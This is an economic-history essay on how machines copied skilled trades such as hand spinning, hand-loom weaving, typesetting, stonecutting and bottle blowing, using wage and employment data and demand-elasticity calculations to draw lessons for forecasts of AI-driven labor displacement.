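# Historical cases of skill becoming copyable and what they imply for forecasts of AI labor displacement

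## What does it mean for a skill to become copyable?

A skill becomes copyable when people can reproduce it without training another person for as long as the first one trained. This has happened to several trades since the late eighteenth century. Spinning machines copied the work of hand spinners in Britain, the linotype (a machine that sets type from a keyboard) copied much of the hand typesetter's work in the 1890s, and records and radio did something similar to live music. Computers later took over much clerical work. Forecasters have returned to these cases because of AI agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent is software, so anyone with the model and enough computing power can run many copies of it.

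Older episodes are worth studying because they are over. Schneider and Vipond (2023) point out in *The Past and Future of Work* that recent technologies are still changing the labor market, while the industrial revolution of about 1750 to 1850 offers complete cycles, long enough to follow workers to the end of their careers and their children after them. They also find the history in most popular books on automation superficial, and warn that a badly matched comparison produces a poor projection even when the data are good. Matching the cases requires a few concepts, starting with the price of a skill.

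### The price of a skill, and its loss

Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions. The median controller earns $137,380 a year and the median crossing guard $36,370, according to figures the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson (2024) used to open a lecture on expertise. Almost any adult could do the guard's job after a short briefing, while a controller needs years of training. The skill premium is the amount a worker earns above an untrained worker's pay. Here it is about $101,000 a year, if we treat the guard as the untrained worker and ignore all other differences between the two jobs.

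Some of that premium repays the cost of training. The rest comes from scarcity. Autor and Thompson write in *Expertise* (2025) that expertise both earns extra pay and keeps other people out. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) illustrates the scarcity part with a hypothetical economy in which the number of coders is fixed at six and buyers want more than the six can produce. Each coder earns about six times what she could outside the trade. Imas, Koh and Legg argue that this scarcity income would disappear if firms could run an equally good AI coder for the price of some computing.

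After studying American printers, stonecutters and glass-bottle blowers, George Barnett used the term "displacement of skill" in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926) for the loss of the chance to sell a skill at the price it would have fetched without the machine. Workers can suffer this loss even if they keep their jobs. Barnett would measure it by adding up the present value of all the premiums the worker loses.

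Suppose a worker of fifty earns $20,000 a year more than an untrained one and expects to do so for another 15 years. At a discount rate of 5 percent, with the premium counted at the end of each year, her skill is worth

20,000 × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 207,600 dollars.

Suppose a machine now halves the premium. She loses about $103,800 without missing a day of work, so the loss won't appear in the unemployment statistics. If the machine takes five years to reach her workshop, the loss drops to about $60,500. If it forces her into unskilled work at once, she loses the whole $207,600, plus the wages she misses while looking for the new job. For a 30-year-old colleague with 35 working years left, the calculated loss from the same halving is larger, about $163,700, but he also has more time to learn something else.

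Something like the first of these losses seems to be happening in online freelancing. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) used contracts from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to see what predicted clients' choices before and after ChatGPT's release. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, a freelancer's skills and background came to matter less and the hourly rate more. By the end of the period, cheaper workers in the most exposed jobs were winning 7.9 percent more contracts, according to a summary in the UCLA Anderson Review. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that they cannot fully separate changes in how clients judge freelancers from changes in the jobs clients post.

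### Four ways to copy a skill

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, devoted a chapter of *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) to copying. He observed that manufacturers can put almost unlimited care into an original because they spread its cost over many copies. The tool may cost five or even ten thousand times as much as each thing it makes. Whenever a skill is copied, the original is expensive and the copies are cheap, but the cost of an additional copy and the work left for people both vary greatly with the method.

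The first method is to build a machine that does the task with less skilled attendants. The machine copies the product of the skill, often by a process no craftsman would use. The Owens machine, which American factories adopted in the early twentieth century, made glass bottles without a glassblower. Barnett estimated that each operative on its latest forms produced as much as eighteen hand blowers, a ratio that measures the machine's labor-displacing power. Each additional copy requires another machine, with its own rent, upkeep and attendants, so copying can go no faster than manufacturers can build and install machines. Skilled workers keep the work outside the machine's range. In 1924 several hundred blowers were still at work, mostly on cologne and toilet-water bottles in odd shapes and small lots. Sometimes skilled workers also operate the machine. Many employers expected to put untrained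 people at the linotype but soon found printers far more productive.

A recording reproduces a single performance, and the engraved plates Babbage described are an early example. An engraver might spend one or two years cutting a copper plate that gave no more than five hundred perfect prints, so each print took roughly a day of skilled work. Steel plates lasted longer. An eminent artist who compared a bank note from the first thousand off a steel plate with one printed after the seventy-thousandth could hardly tell which came first. Over that many prints, two years of engraving is about five minutes per print. Each further copy takes only paper, ink and a turn of the press. But a plate prints only one picture, so a different picture still requires an engraver.

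A program copies a skill as a written procedure. Accounting clerks used to record transactions, reconcile bank statements and compile tables by following rules that programmers could translate into code. Once somebody has paid for the programming, each further copy costs almost nothing. But somebody must first be able to state the whole procedure, so for decades this method was limited to tasks with explicit rules, and clerks still handled the problems that the rules did not settle.

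Developers train an AI model without a written procedure, using examples, chiefly text and code that people have produced, and then the model's own attempts at tasks, along with assessments of those attempts. Some of these assessments come from professionals. The company Mercor, for example, offers finance experts up to $150 an hour, and also hires lawyers, linguists and astronomers, to assess how well an AI system does small tasks such as writing a financial memo or drafting a legal brief (Fortune, 2026). Mercor pays an expert once for each hour of this work, and every copy of the model includes what it learned from the expert's assessments.

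Each additional copy of a model needs computing power for as long as it runs, so adding an agent is more like hiring a temp than copying a spreadsheet program. Agents could still be plentiful. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that two years' production of hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of the most capable agents. The work that still needs a person is harder to identify than it was with a bottle machine, because it keeps changing. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). This was one employer's test at one date, but it suggests that a person must still check and finish the work.

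### From tasks to jobs

An occupation consists of many tasks, and a technology seldom copies all of them. Economists therefore describe automation as a transfer of tasks from workers to machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the result the displacement effect. Their term concerns who does the task, while Barnett's similar term concerns the price at which a worker can sell a skill. That price does not necessarily fall when a machine takes over a task.

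When computers take over part of a job, the effect on pay and employment depends largely on which tasks they take. Autor and Thompson compare two groups of American clerks whose routine work was computerized between 1980 and 2018. Bookkeepers and accounting clerks lost mainly the simpler part of their job and kept the part that requires specialized knowledge. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $13 to about $18. Stock and inventory clerks lost the more expert part, such as computing prices and checking goods against specifications, and kept the counting and shelving. More people could then do the job, and the number of clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. The two occupations would have looked much alike in 1980 on a measure of how exposed their routine tasks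 were. Autor and Thompson also allow that the number of bookkeepers may have fallen because productivity grew faster than the demand for bookkeeping.

Demand is the second part of the account. A cheaper process usually means a cheaper product, and people buy more of it. How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Early economists such as Jean-Baptiste Say thought that the extra sales would usually create more jobs than the machine removed. Barnett gave a reason to doubt this, which is that labor is only part of the price, the materials cost as much as before, and the machine itself has to be paid for.

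If a $10 article is half labor and half materials, a machine that lets one worker do the work of four cuts the labor cost from $5 to $1.25. If the machine itself adds 75 cents per article, the new price is $7. The price has fallen by 30 percent but the labor in each article has fallen by 75 percent, so buyers would have to take four times as many articles to keep all the old workers busy. With a demand elasticity of one, they would buy perhaps a third more, and about a third of the old workforce could make all the articles they wanted. Demand does sometimes respond strongly enough, as it did for American printing after about 1897, when publishers competed by making their newspapers bigger. In the stonecutting and glass-bottle trades, Barnett found no increase of that size that he could attribute to the lower price.

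The third part is new work, meaning tasks or job titles that did not exist before the technology spread. "Linotype operator" was one such title, and by January 1904 the American printers' union counted 10,604 operators of typesetting machines. A more recent example is the task of assessing an AI system's legal briefs. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the gain to workers from new tasks the reinstatement effect. It counteracts displacement, but the two need not balance. They attribute the slower growth of American employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth.

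### Who gains when a trade survives

Because tasks, demand and new work change independently, a trade can prosper while some of the people in it do badly. In the clearest example, the number of skilled workers in printing rose steadily as the linotype spread, but most older hand typesetters could not get work on the machine. Younger men moved to the machines from other branches of the trade, and newcomers mostly filled the places they left. Total employment figures alone would have hidden the harm to the older typesetters.

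It helps to distinguish incumbents, the workers already in a trade when the technology arrives, from entrants, those who would have joined it afterwards. Incumbents have already trained, while entrants can still choose another trade, or may get into this one more easily than before. Thompson, in an article from MIT Sloan, gives the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets lost its value when satellite navigation came in. Wages fell, so established drivers lost their premium, and the number of drivers grew as people who had never learned the streets found jobs.

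New entrants to a trade do not always fare better than older workers. Barnett noted that if a trade keeps taking apprentices while a machine slowly spreads, the newcomers bear the losses that the slow pace spared their elders. Bottle blowing took on considerable numbers of apprentices in most years between 1905 and 1917, even as the number of skilled blowers and machine operators fell from 9,000 to 4,000.

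Schneider and Vipond observe that new jobs have outnumbered lost ones over the last two hundred years, but some workers became unemployed or saw their skills lose value, and the damage may have lasted in particular places and families. Total employment may therefore hold up even if some workers, such as bookkeepers, end up worse off.

A forecaster who wants to use an old case has to ask what happened to pay, both for those who stayed in the trade and for those who left it, and how fast the change came relative to the length of a working life. The forecaster also has to ask who lost, incumbents or entrants, old or young, and whether the new work went to the same people or to others in another town. Barnett named five factors that determine how much skill a machine displaces, including the speed of its arrival and the usefulness of the old skill in running it. He treated the workers' resistance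 separately, but it can change the answers to the other questions. From 1889 the printers' union required that practical printers run the typesetting machines in every office under its control, and Barnett judged that the rule did much to limit the displacement.

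## What happened to the pay of hand spinners and hand-loom weavers?

Making cloth mainly involves spinning fibre into yarn and weaving the yarn. British inventors mechanized spinning from the 1760s and weaving about forty years later. Cheap machine-made yarn made weavers scarce and well paid, and their high pay made it worth building a machine to replace them. Most hand spinners lost their work, while hand-loom weavers kept theirs for decades, though their pay eventually fell far below a labourer's.

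### Hand spinning

The economic historian Benjamin Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8 percent of the population, spun by hand around 1770. Nearly all were women, with some children, and they spun at home between spells of farm work. Spinning was probably the largest occupation outside agriculture. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century and 300 by about 1795, according to figures quoted in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024).

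Spinning took skill, but spinners were not paid extra for it. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, gathered more than 2,500 records of spinners' pay, many from the account books of merchants and parishes. In the 1770s spinners earned an average of about 4.5d a day (d is the old penny, twelve to the shilling), while women in casual jobs earned about 6d and men about 12d. By the 1800s the spinners' average had slipped to 3.7d, while the daily cost of a modest basket of goods for one adult had risen from 3.7d to 4.9d. The average spinner's pay had once covered the basket but now covered only about three-quarters of it. The records come from different places in different decades, so small changes in the average are unreliable, but the rise in living costs alone would have left spinners much poorer.

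*The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, gives a steeper fall in spinners' pay in the Eastern Counties, from 7d or 8d a day to 4d over forty years. The earlier figure may be too high, since Humphries and Schneider found that contemporary commentators tended to exaggerate spinners' earnings. The trade was also moving from those counties to other parts of the country.

Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider estimated the loss of work from more than 200 written sources, mainly three surveys. The agricultural writer Arthur Young, who toured England around 1770, reported spinning in more than half of the places he described. Frederick Eden, who surveyed the poor in 1797, still found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. In 1834 a commission on poor relief received replies from 1,563 parishes. In 34 percent of them women had little or irregular work, and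 in another 14 percent they had none. Schneider also compared the places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 replies. Only one had little or irregular work for women around 1770, but half did by 1834, and spinning had vanished from all of them.

Textile factories did not replace the lost work. In the 1851 census they employed less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider (2023), in *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, concludes that about 7.5 percent of the population would have needed to find other work. Some did, but the sources do not show how many. Falling demand for farm labour also contributed to the distress of 1834, although several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning unprompted. Schneider dates the effects from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s, a period longer than most working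 lives.

The new factory jobs paid better but were far from many hand spinners. In a 2018 article for the *British Academy Review*, Humphries and Schneider put factory spinners' pay in the 1790s at about twice the long-run average for hand spinning. But the early mills needed water power and stood mostly in the Peak District and south-west Lancashire, while hand spinners lived all over the country. Mill owners also wanted women and children and had few jobs for men, so a farm labourer who moved his family there might find no work himself. Many owners took orphans from the parishes instead.

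*Observations on the Loss of Woollen Spinning, 1794*, an account from about that year in the Modern History Sourcebook, says that a labourer's wife and four children could add six or seven shillings a week by spinning. It was written in support of the spinners, but the figure is believable because, divided among five people over six days, it comes to about 2.5d each a day, less than the average in the account books. A farm labourer earned about seven shillings a week at the time, so a family like this one would have lost nearly half its income if it lost its spinning work, even if the husband's wage stayed the same.

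Acemoglu and Johnson take a milder view of the episode. They quote the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who believed that growing trade soon absorbed displaced spinners, largely into weaving. The Hammonds' evidence was that riots against spinning machines stopped after 1779, but this is weak evidence about whether women in Suffolk could find work in 1800. Cotton weaving also added only about 200,000 hand workers between 1780 and 1820. Even if all of them had been spinners, they would have been less than a third of the 700,000, and much of the new work went to men in the north.

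### The weavers' golden age

Hand-loom weavers mostly worked at home for manufacturers who supplied the yarn and paid them by the piece. In 1768 a weaver in Manchester earned about 70 percent of a building labourer's wage. From the late 1790s weavers earned much more than labourers. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates that between 1793 and 1817 their earnings averaged 93 percent more than they would have at the 1768 ratio. That is about 1.35 times a labourer's pay. Allen also writes that weavers earned double or triple a labourer's pay, which can only be true of the best years.

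The weavers' extra pay came from a higher price for cloth. A 29-yard piece of printer's cloth, a standard product, sold for about 300d in 1800–1817. Allen estimates that it would have sold for 245d if weavers had still earned 70 percent of a labourer's wage. By his figures, a good weaver made about 2.1 pieces a week, so the extra 55d a piece brought the weaver about 116d a week, or nearly ten shillings, and anyone who could make the cloth without a hand weaver stood to gain part of that sum.

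Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, patented a power loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 on the idea but never built a profitable one. William Horrocks of Stockport succeeded with a design he patented in 1802. His loom averaged 35 picks a minute (a pick is one pass of the shuttle), while a good hand weaver averaged 65. But Horrocks could run his looms for 12 to 14 hours a day and staff them with women, who earned less than hand weavers. From 1803, a machine that stiffened the yarn with flour before weaving allowed one worker, with an assistant, to run two looms.

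Allen modeled the costs of a 100-loom mill to find how fast a power loom had to run to compete. With cloth at 300d a piece, it needed 33 picks a minute, just under what Horrocks achieved. At 245d it would have needed about 70, which loom builders did not reach until shortly before 1822. By this estimate, the weavers' high pay made the power loom arrive nearly two decades earlier.

Ulster's linen industry supports the argument. Power looms for cotton could weave linen with only minor changes, yet Irish manufacturers still used hand weavers in the 1840s because they cost about a shilling a day. After the Famine the workforce shrank, wages rose, and power looms began to spread in the 1850s. Allen even suggests that without the golden age nobody might have invented the power loom. His model better supports a delay, since somebody could still have paid for the extra development later. His similar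 explanation for the spinning machines is more doubtful, because Humphries and Schneider found no jump in spinners' pay before the inventions. Allen disputed their sources and methods, and they defended them in *Losing the thread* (2020).

### Falling pay in a growing trade

Allen's estimates for British cotton weaving show how slowly the power loom spread at first.

| Year | Share of cloth woven by power | Power looms | Hand-loom weavers |
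|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1780 | none | none | 37,000 |
| 1792 | no figure | no figure | 95,000 |
| 1806 | 0% | hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | 108,894 | 188,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1850 | 97% | 249,627 | 43,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

Pay fell much earlier than employment. A series George Wood compiled in 1910, which Acemoglu and Johnson use, puts a hand-loom weaver's weekly earnings at 240 pence in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. The number of weavers rose by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820 and then held steady until 1830, so employment figures alone would not have shown that weavers had lost more than two-thirds of their pay.

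Earnings varied widely around these averages because weavers worked at different speeds and rates differed by town and season, but other records also show a fall. A family of six near Colne, in Lancashire, could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, 25 shillings in 1819 and 12 shillings in 1833. After loom repairs, rent and similar costs, it had nearly 47 shillings left for food, clothing and everything else in 1814, and less than 8 in 1833. Weavers also seem to have worked longer for this lower pay. By reputation, they worked four days a week in the golden age and six days of 14 to 16 hours by the 1830s.

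Many weavers stayed in the trade because they had few other jobs to go to. Until the 1820s the cotton factories grew too slowly to take in many of them. In 1820 power-loom weaving employed only about 11,000 people, and the mills preferred women and children. Farming offered little, and real wages in coal mining and building had not risen. Working at home also let a weaver choose his hours and work beside his wife and children, who wound bobbins or took a turn at the loom. The historian E. P. Thompson wrote that weavers saw entering a mill as a fall in status, from a self-directed man to a "hand". But independence cannot be the whole explanation, since the number of weavers fell rapidly once factory work of all kinds had expanded.

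Pay probably fell further because weavers stayed in the trade. When the rate for a piece drops and a weaver has no other income, he has to weave more pieces to feed his family. If thousands of families do the same, more hand-woven cloth reaches the market and the rate drops again.

### How much of the fall did the power loom cause?

Most of the fall in hand-loom weavers' pay came too early for the power loom to have been its main cause. Weekly pay fell by 165d between 1806 and 1830, but 141d of that fall had come by 1820, when power looms still wove only a tenth of the cloth. The rates for weaving muslin at Bolton began to fall soon after 1800. The first power looms made coarse calico and could not weave fine cloth such as muslin, so they probably did not compete with the Bolton weavers.

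Easy entry explains these early losses better. Weaving was quick to learn and needed little equipment, and the number of weavers grew fivefold between 1780 and 1806. The high pay of the golden age came from a sudden shortage of weavers, which newcomers ended. The last to join fared worst. A man who started weaving at twenty in 1810 caught the end of the good pay and was in his early forties when the jobs began to disappear.

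The end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 and the slump that followed also reduced weavers' pay, but other workers' pay fell too. Coal hewers' pay in Northumberland fell by about a quarter, from 3.37 shillings a day in 1813–14 to 2.49 shillings in 1819, while the Colne family's earnings halved over much the same period. By 1833 the hewers were back at 3.37 shillings, but the family's earnings had halved again. The slump can explain part of the fall in weavers' pay after 1814, but not why it never recovered.

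The power loom is the most likely reason for that. Improved looms averaged about 76 picks a minute after 1822 and 100 by 1836, and their number rose sevenfold between 1820 and 1832. Hand weavers had to compete with machine-made cloth that kept getting cheaper, so their pay could fall even where no machine replaced them. This may be why, as *The Industrial Revolution* reports, an official inquiry into the weavers' distress heard that the power loom had put comparatively few cotton hand looms out of use. By the middle of the century a building labourer earned three to four times as much as a hand weaver, according to Allen, up from less than one and a half times as much before the boom. Competition from newcomers could explain the loss of the golden-age premium, but a fall this far below the pre-boom level is hard to explain without the power loom.

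### The weavers and the national average

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that machines raise wages when they create new tasks for workers or lead other industries to hire, provided workers also have the power to claim a share of the gains. Spinning machines created demand for weavers. By the time the power loom arrived, machines already did most of the spinning, and no other industry was growing fast enough to employ the weavers. British workers also had no legal right to bargain collectively, and fewer than one in ten men could vote before 1832.

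The argument about hiring fits the weavers well, but not the spinners, most of whom could not take the new weaving jobs. The argument about power is harder to test, because weavers also had no vote and no right to bargain during the golden age, when their pay rose because they were scarce.

Wages in the rest of the economy did little to make up for the spinners' and weavers' losses. Allen coined the term "Engels' pause" for the decades in the early nineteenth century when output per worker grew but real wages hardly did. Friedrich Engels described the condition of English workers in 1845, near the end of the pause. The economic historian Charles Feinstein estimated that real wages rose by only 12 percent between 1780 and 1840, far less than productivity.

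Gregory Clark, another economic historian, estimates that real wages rose by 51 percent between 1815 and 1851, compared with 21 percent in Feinstein's estimate and 25 percent in Allen's. All three use similar money wages, so the disagreement is about prices. Clark's first index gave bread and flour 18.5 percent of a working family's budget, partly on the authority of a political pamphlet from 1734. Feinstein gave them about 30 percent. Clark later raised his figure to about the same level and still found the larger gain, so the weight given to bread does not settle the disagreement. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's index. Even on Clark's figures, real wages rose little until well into the 1810s, and most historians now agree that they grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s.

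Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who doubts that technology has ever caused mass long-term unemployment, points to other reasons for the slow growth in living standards. War raised the price of grain, harvests were bad, and the population grew faster than ever before. These are good reasons not to blame machinery alone. Cotton made up only 7 to 8 percent of the British economy in 1811–13, so the weavers' losses could not have held down the national average by themselves. But Mokyr and two co-authors wrote in 2015 that, by many estimates, labourers' wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect productivity gains.

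The hand spinners are mostly missing from this dispute because a real-wage index tracks the pay of people who have work. When a labourer's wife lost her spinning work, her family became poorer, but the average wage stayed the same. Schneider therefore argues that historians must count unemployment as well as wages when they judge how industrialization affected living standards.

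## Why did some skilled trades survive their machines while others did not?

The linotype left American printers with more skilled jobs than before, while automatic machines almost ended the blowing of glass bottles by hand. Barnett compared four machines introduced in American trades between the late 1880s and the early 1920s to find out why the results differed. He concluded that a trade was in most danger when one machine worker could replace many hand workers and the machine soon spread to everything the trade made. Rising demand saved some jobs, as did machines that still needed the old skill, but neither was enough when one machine worker could replace very many hand workers.

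### Four machines

In 1887 compositors, the printers who set type, still worked much as their predecessors had four hundred years earlier. The linotype changed how they worked within about ten years. The stone-planer cut flat surfaces and mouldings on limestone, marble and other soft building stone, work that stonecutters had done with hammer and chisel.

Bottle making was mechanized in two stages. With a semi-automatic machine, a worker gathered molten glass from the furnace and the machine pressed and blew it into shape. The automatic Owens machine gathered the glass by suction, and from about 1917 cheaper feeding devices supplied it automatically by a different method.

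| Machine | Hand workers' output per operator | Years to full introduction | Demand for the product | Use of the old skill on the machine | Outcome for the trade |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype | 4 | About 10 | Cheaper typesetting led to much more of it | Nearly all | More skilled jobs, but few for older typesetters |
| Semi-automatic bottle machine | 4 | 6 to 7 | Grew fast, mostly for other reasons | Some | Few left the trade |
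| Stone-planer | 8 | About 7 | Did not grow | Some, but few got the work | About half left the trade |
| Automatic bottle machine | 18 | 12 for the Owens, 5 for the feeding devices | Grew by half, mostly for other reasons | Very little | Most skilled jobs disappeared |

The second column is Barnett's measure of labor-displacing power. His figure of 4 for the semi-automatic machine fits the later models. On the early ones, two workers made 4,300 quart fruit jars a day, while three hand blowers made 3,600, so each machine worker replaced only about 1.8 blowers. *The Effects of Mechanization* (Jerome, 1934) gives US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in which semi-automatic machines cut the labor per bottle by 29 to 71 percent and automatic ones by 86 to 97 percent. Those savings correspond to ratios of about 1.4 to 3.4 and 7 to 33, so Barnett's 4 looks slightly high and his 18 for the automatic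 machine is well inside the range.

The first bottle machines did little harm to hand blowers because Americans were buying far more bottles. By 1905 about 250 machines were doing work that would have taken 1,500 hand blowers, but the number of hand blowers in the country still rose from 6,000 in 1897 to 9,000 in 1905. Most displaced jar blowers could move to making other kinds of bottles.

The automatic machine eliminated much more skilled work. In 1905 about 10,000 skilled workers and apprentices made 12 million gross of bottles (a gross is 144). In 1924 fewer than 3,000 workers made about 18 million gross. The loss of skilled work was even larger than these totals suggest, because about 1,500 of the workers in 1924 only tended automatic machines. About 1,000 hand blowers and 300 operators of semi-automatic machines remained. A blower earned about seven dollars a day in 1924, roughly the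 same as in 1907, while union wage rates in general had more than doubled.

The stonecutters lost jobs but kept their pay. There were 20,000 to 25,000 of them in 1900, and by 1915 the planer and other new tools were doing the work of at least 10,000. Stonecutters' hourly pay rose about 29 percent between 1900 and 1914, based on chaining two wage series that Barnett printed. Granite cutters, whose stone the planer could not work, gained about 30 percent. Bricklayers gained 42 percent, so the stonecutters fell behind the best-organized building trade.

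### Why 36,000 typesetters did not lose their jobs

Barnett estimated that the linotypes running in the United States and Canada at the start of 1904, about 7,500 of them, did the work of 36,000 hand compositors. If each machine did the work of four compositors, the total would be 30,000. Many offices ran their machines for two or three shifts, with about three operators to every two machines, which raises the total to 45,000. Barnett then took off a fifth because operators worked eight hours a day and hand compositors had worked ten.

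He called this the potential displacement, meaning the number of hand compositors who would have been needed to do the machines' work. Far fewer actually lost their jobs. No national count exists, but the secretary of the New York printers' union reported on 15 offices in 1895. Their 293 linotypes were setting as much type as about 1,000 hand compositors, even on a single shift. The offices had cut their printers from 1,512 to 968, a loss of 544, or fewer than two per machine.

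Part of the gap exists because somebody had to run the machines. Between 300 and 400 of the printers who stayed in the New York offices ran them. Nationally, the 7,500 machines needed about 11,000 operators, nearly all of them printers.

The rest of the gap comes from demand. Before the linotype, many newspapers saved on typesetting by filling space with ready-made plates of text. Most offices with machines stopped using the plates, which gave their own printers more to do. Compositors were also lucky that publishers competed to print bigger papers. A compositor set each page only once, however many copies were sold, so if publishers had instead cut their prices and sold more copies of the same paper, the extra work would have gone to the men who ran the presses.

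Because of this growth, the 36,000 includes a lot of typesetting that nobody would have ordered at the old price. Jerome showed how much this can matter with figures for tire making, where productivity rose quickly between 1922 and 1929. The gain was equivalent to 35,888 workers at 1929 output, but only 13,215 at the smaller output of 1922. Barnett's estimate also uses the later, larger output, so it measures how much work the machines did and is a poor guide to how many people they put out of work.

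Some printers lost their jobs, mainly between 1894 and 1896, but the linotype's effect is hard to separate from that of the depression that began in 1893. In October 1893, a fifth of the German-language printers' union was out of work, yet only about an eighth of the linotypes made by 1903 had been built by then. Printers and publishers generally believed that by 1900, newspapers that had installed linotypes around 1895 employed as many printers as before.

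### Five factors

Barnett's five factors were how fast the machine arrived, how easily workers could move within the trade, how much demand grew, how many hand workers each operator replaced, and how useful the old skill was on the machine.

The Owens machine did the most damage even though it took the longest to spread. It made heavy bottles first and could not make small, light ones well until about 1915. Its owners also licensed it only to selected manufacturers. The delay could have let displaced blowers keep using their skill if they had filled every vacancy in the branches that still worked by hand, but many could not take those jobs. A factory usually converted all its work of one kind at once, so its blowers had to learn to make another kind of bottle or move to another town. A man who had specialized in fruit jars could not readily blow beer bottles, and many blowers had families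 and houses that kept them from moving. Manufacturers complained of a shortage of hand blowers even in the years of heaviest displacement, and they kept training apprentices.

The planer made it cheaper to finish stone near the quarry, so stonecutting moved from the cities to places like Bedford, Indiana. Stonecutters were unusually willing to travel, but too few followed the work. New men entered the trade at the quarries while experienced stonecutters lost their jobs elsewhere.

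The old skill was worth most where the operator set the pace. A linotype cost its owner about the same in rent, power and interest however much type it produced. Suppose that cost was $4 a day, and that a printer paid $4 a day could set 40,000 ems (the printers' unit of type) while an untrained worker paid $2 could set 25,000. The printer's type would cost 20 cents per thousand ems and the untrained worker's 24 cents, so the owner would save money by hiring the printer. An Owens bottle machine ran at the same speed whoever watched it, so its owner had no reason to pay for a glassblower.

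The size of the skill premium mattered too. In 1905 a blower earned three or four times as much as a laborer, so few could have accepted an attendant's wage without a huge loss. By 1917 a blower earned only twice as much. When the feeding devices arrived, manufacturers were willing to pay experienced men a little more than laborers, and displaced operators were willing to take it. About a third of the 2,000 people who had worked semi-automatic machines in 1917 stayed in the industry this way. Jerome likewise thought displaced workers probably found it harder to adjust without loss when the change was fast and their skill premium was high.

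### How much demand would have saved the jobs?

The example is again an article whose cost is half labor and half materials, and a machine that lets one worker do the work of four. This time the assumptions favor the machine: it costs nothing, wages stay the same, and the maker passes the whole saving on to buyers.

The labor in each article falls to a quarter, so the price falls from 100 to 50 + 12.5 = 62.5. To keep everybody employed, buyers must take four times as many articles after a price cut of 37.5 percent. If the elasticity of demand is the same at every price, it has to be

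ln 4 ÷ −ln 0.625 ≈ 2.95.

In general, if labor's share of the price is s and output per worker rises k times, the elasticity needed is

ln k ÷ −ln(1 − s + s/k).

If labor makes up half the price, an eightfold gain like the stone-planer's requires a demand elasticity of about 3.6 to keep employment from falling, and an eighteenfold gain requires about 4.5. The required elasticity rises because a product that originally sold for 100 cannot fall below 50, however good the machine is. Going from a fourfold to an eighteenfold gain lowers the price only from 62.5 to 52.8 but removes more than three-quarters of the remaining labor per unit. Any charge for the machine or profit kept by the maker raises the required elasticity further.

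These elasticities are high but not impossible. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen 2019) gives rough estimates for three American industries at an early and a late date.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen argues that when a product is expensive, people have many uses for it that they cannot yet afford. Each fall in price brings some of those uses within reach, until most needs are met and a further fall adds little demand. In his model the price is just the cost of labor, so employment grows if the elasticity of demand is above one. If labor were only half the price, demand would need an elasticity of 2.95 to maintain employment after a fourfold gain in output per worker. Steel's early elasticity would be high enough, but cotton's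 would not. For an eighteenfold gain, only the early elasticity for cars would be high enough. That elasticity fell as cars became cheaper, so the early figure overstates how long demand could have kept up.

None of this would have helped the bottle blowers much. Most buyers of bottles were firms that sold their own products in them, and the bottle was a small part of what the final customer paid, so halving the cost of a beer bottle would do little to the price of a beer.

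The bottle figures also show how easily a forecaster could misjudge the effect of price on demand. Between 1904 and 1914, American output of bottles and jars rose by 62 percent, while the price of those made on Owens machines fell by about 15 percent. Dividing the log change in output by the log change in price gives an elasticity of about 3. But output of the kinds the Owens machine made was growing just as fast before the machine arrived. Barnett attributed most of the increase to a growing preference for food and drink packed in glass, which people thought more sanitary. By contrast, the price of Bedford limestone set in a Chicago building fell by about 40 percent between the late 1880s and 1913, yet sales of cut stone did not grow, because builders were turning to concrete and terra cotta.

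### Why the machine usually mattered most

Barnett divided his factors into those that displace skilled workers and those that offset the displacement. The displacing factors are how much labor the machine can displace and how quickly engineers adapt it to the trade's different products. Both depend on mechanical facts and can be very small or very large. The offsetting factors are mainly growth in demand and the movement of workers to other jobs. These depend on buyers' habits and workers' circumstances, which rarely change by as much. Across many cases, the displacing factors should therefore vary more and explain more of the difference in outcomes. The demand calculation supports this conclusion, since an invention can multiply output per worker by any number but can lower the price by no more than labor's share of it.

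His cases fit this view, but four cases are too few to separate the effects of five factors. The linotype had low displacing power, but operating it also required the printers' skill, and it arrived when publishers wanted more type. If each machine had replaced eight compositors instead of four, the same growth in demand might not have been enough to offset the lost jobs, and no case in the book tests this.

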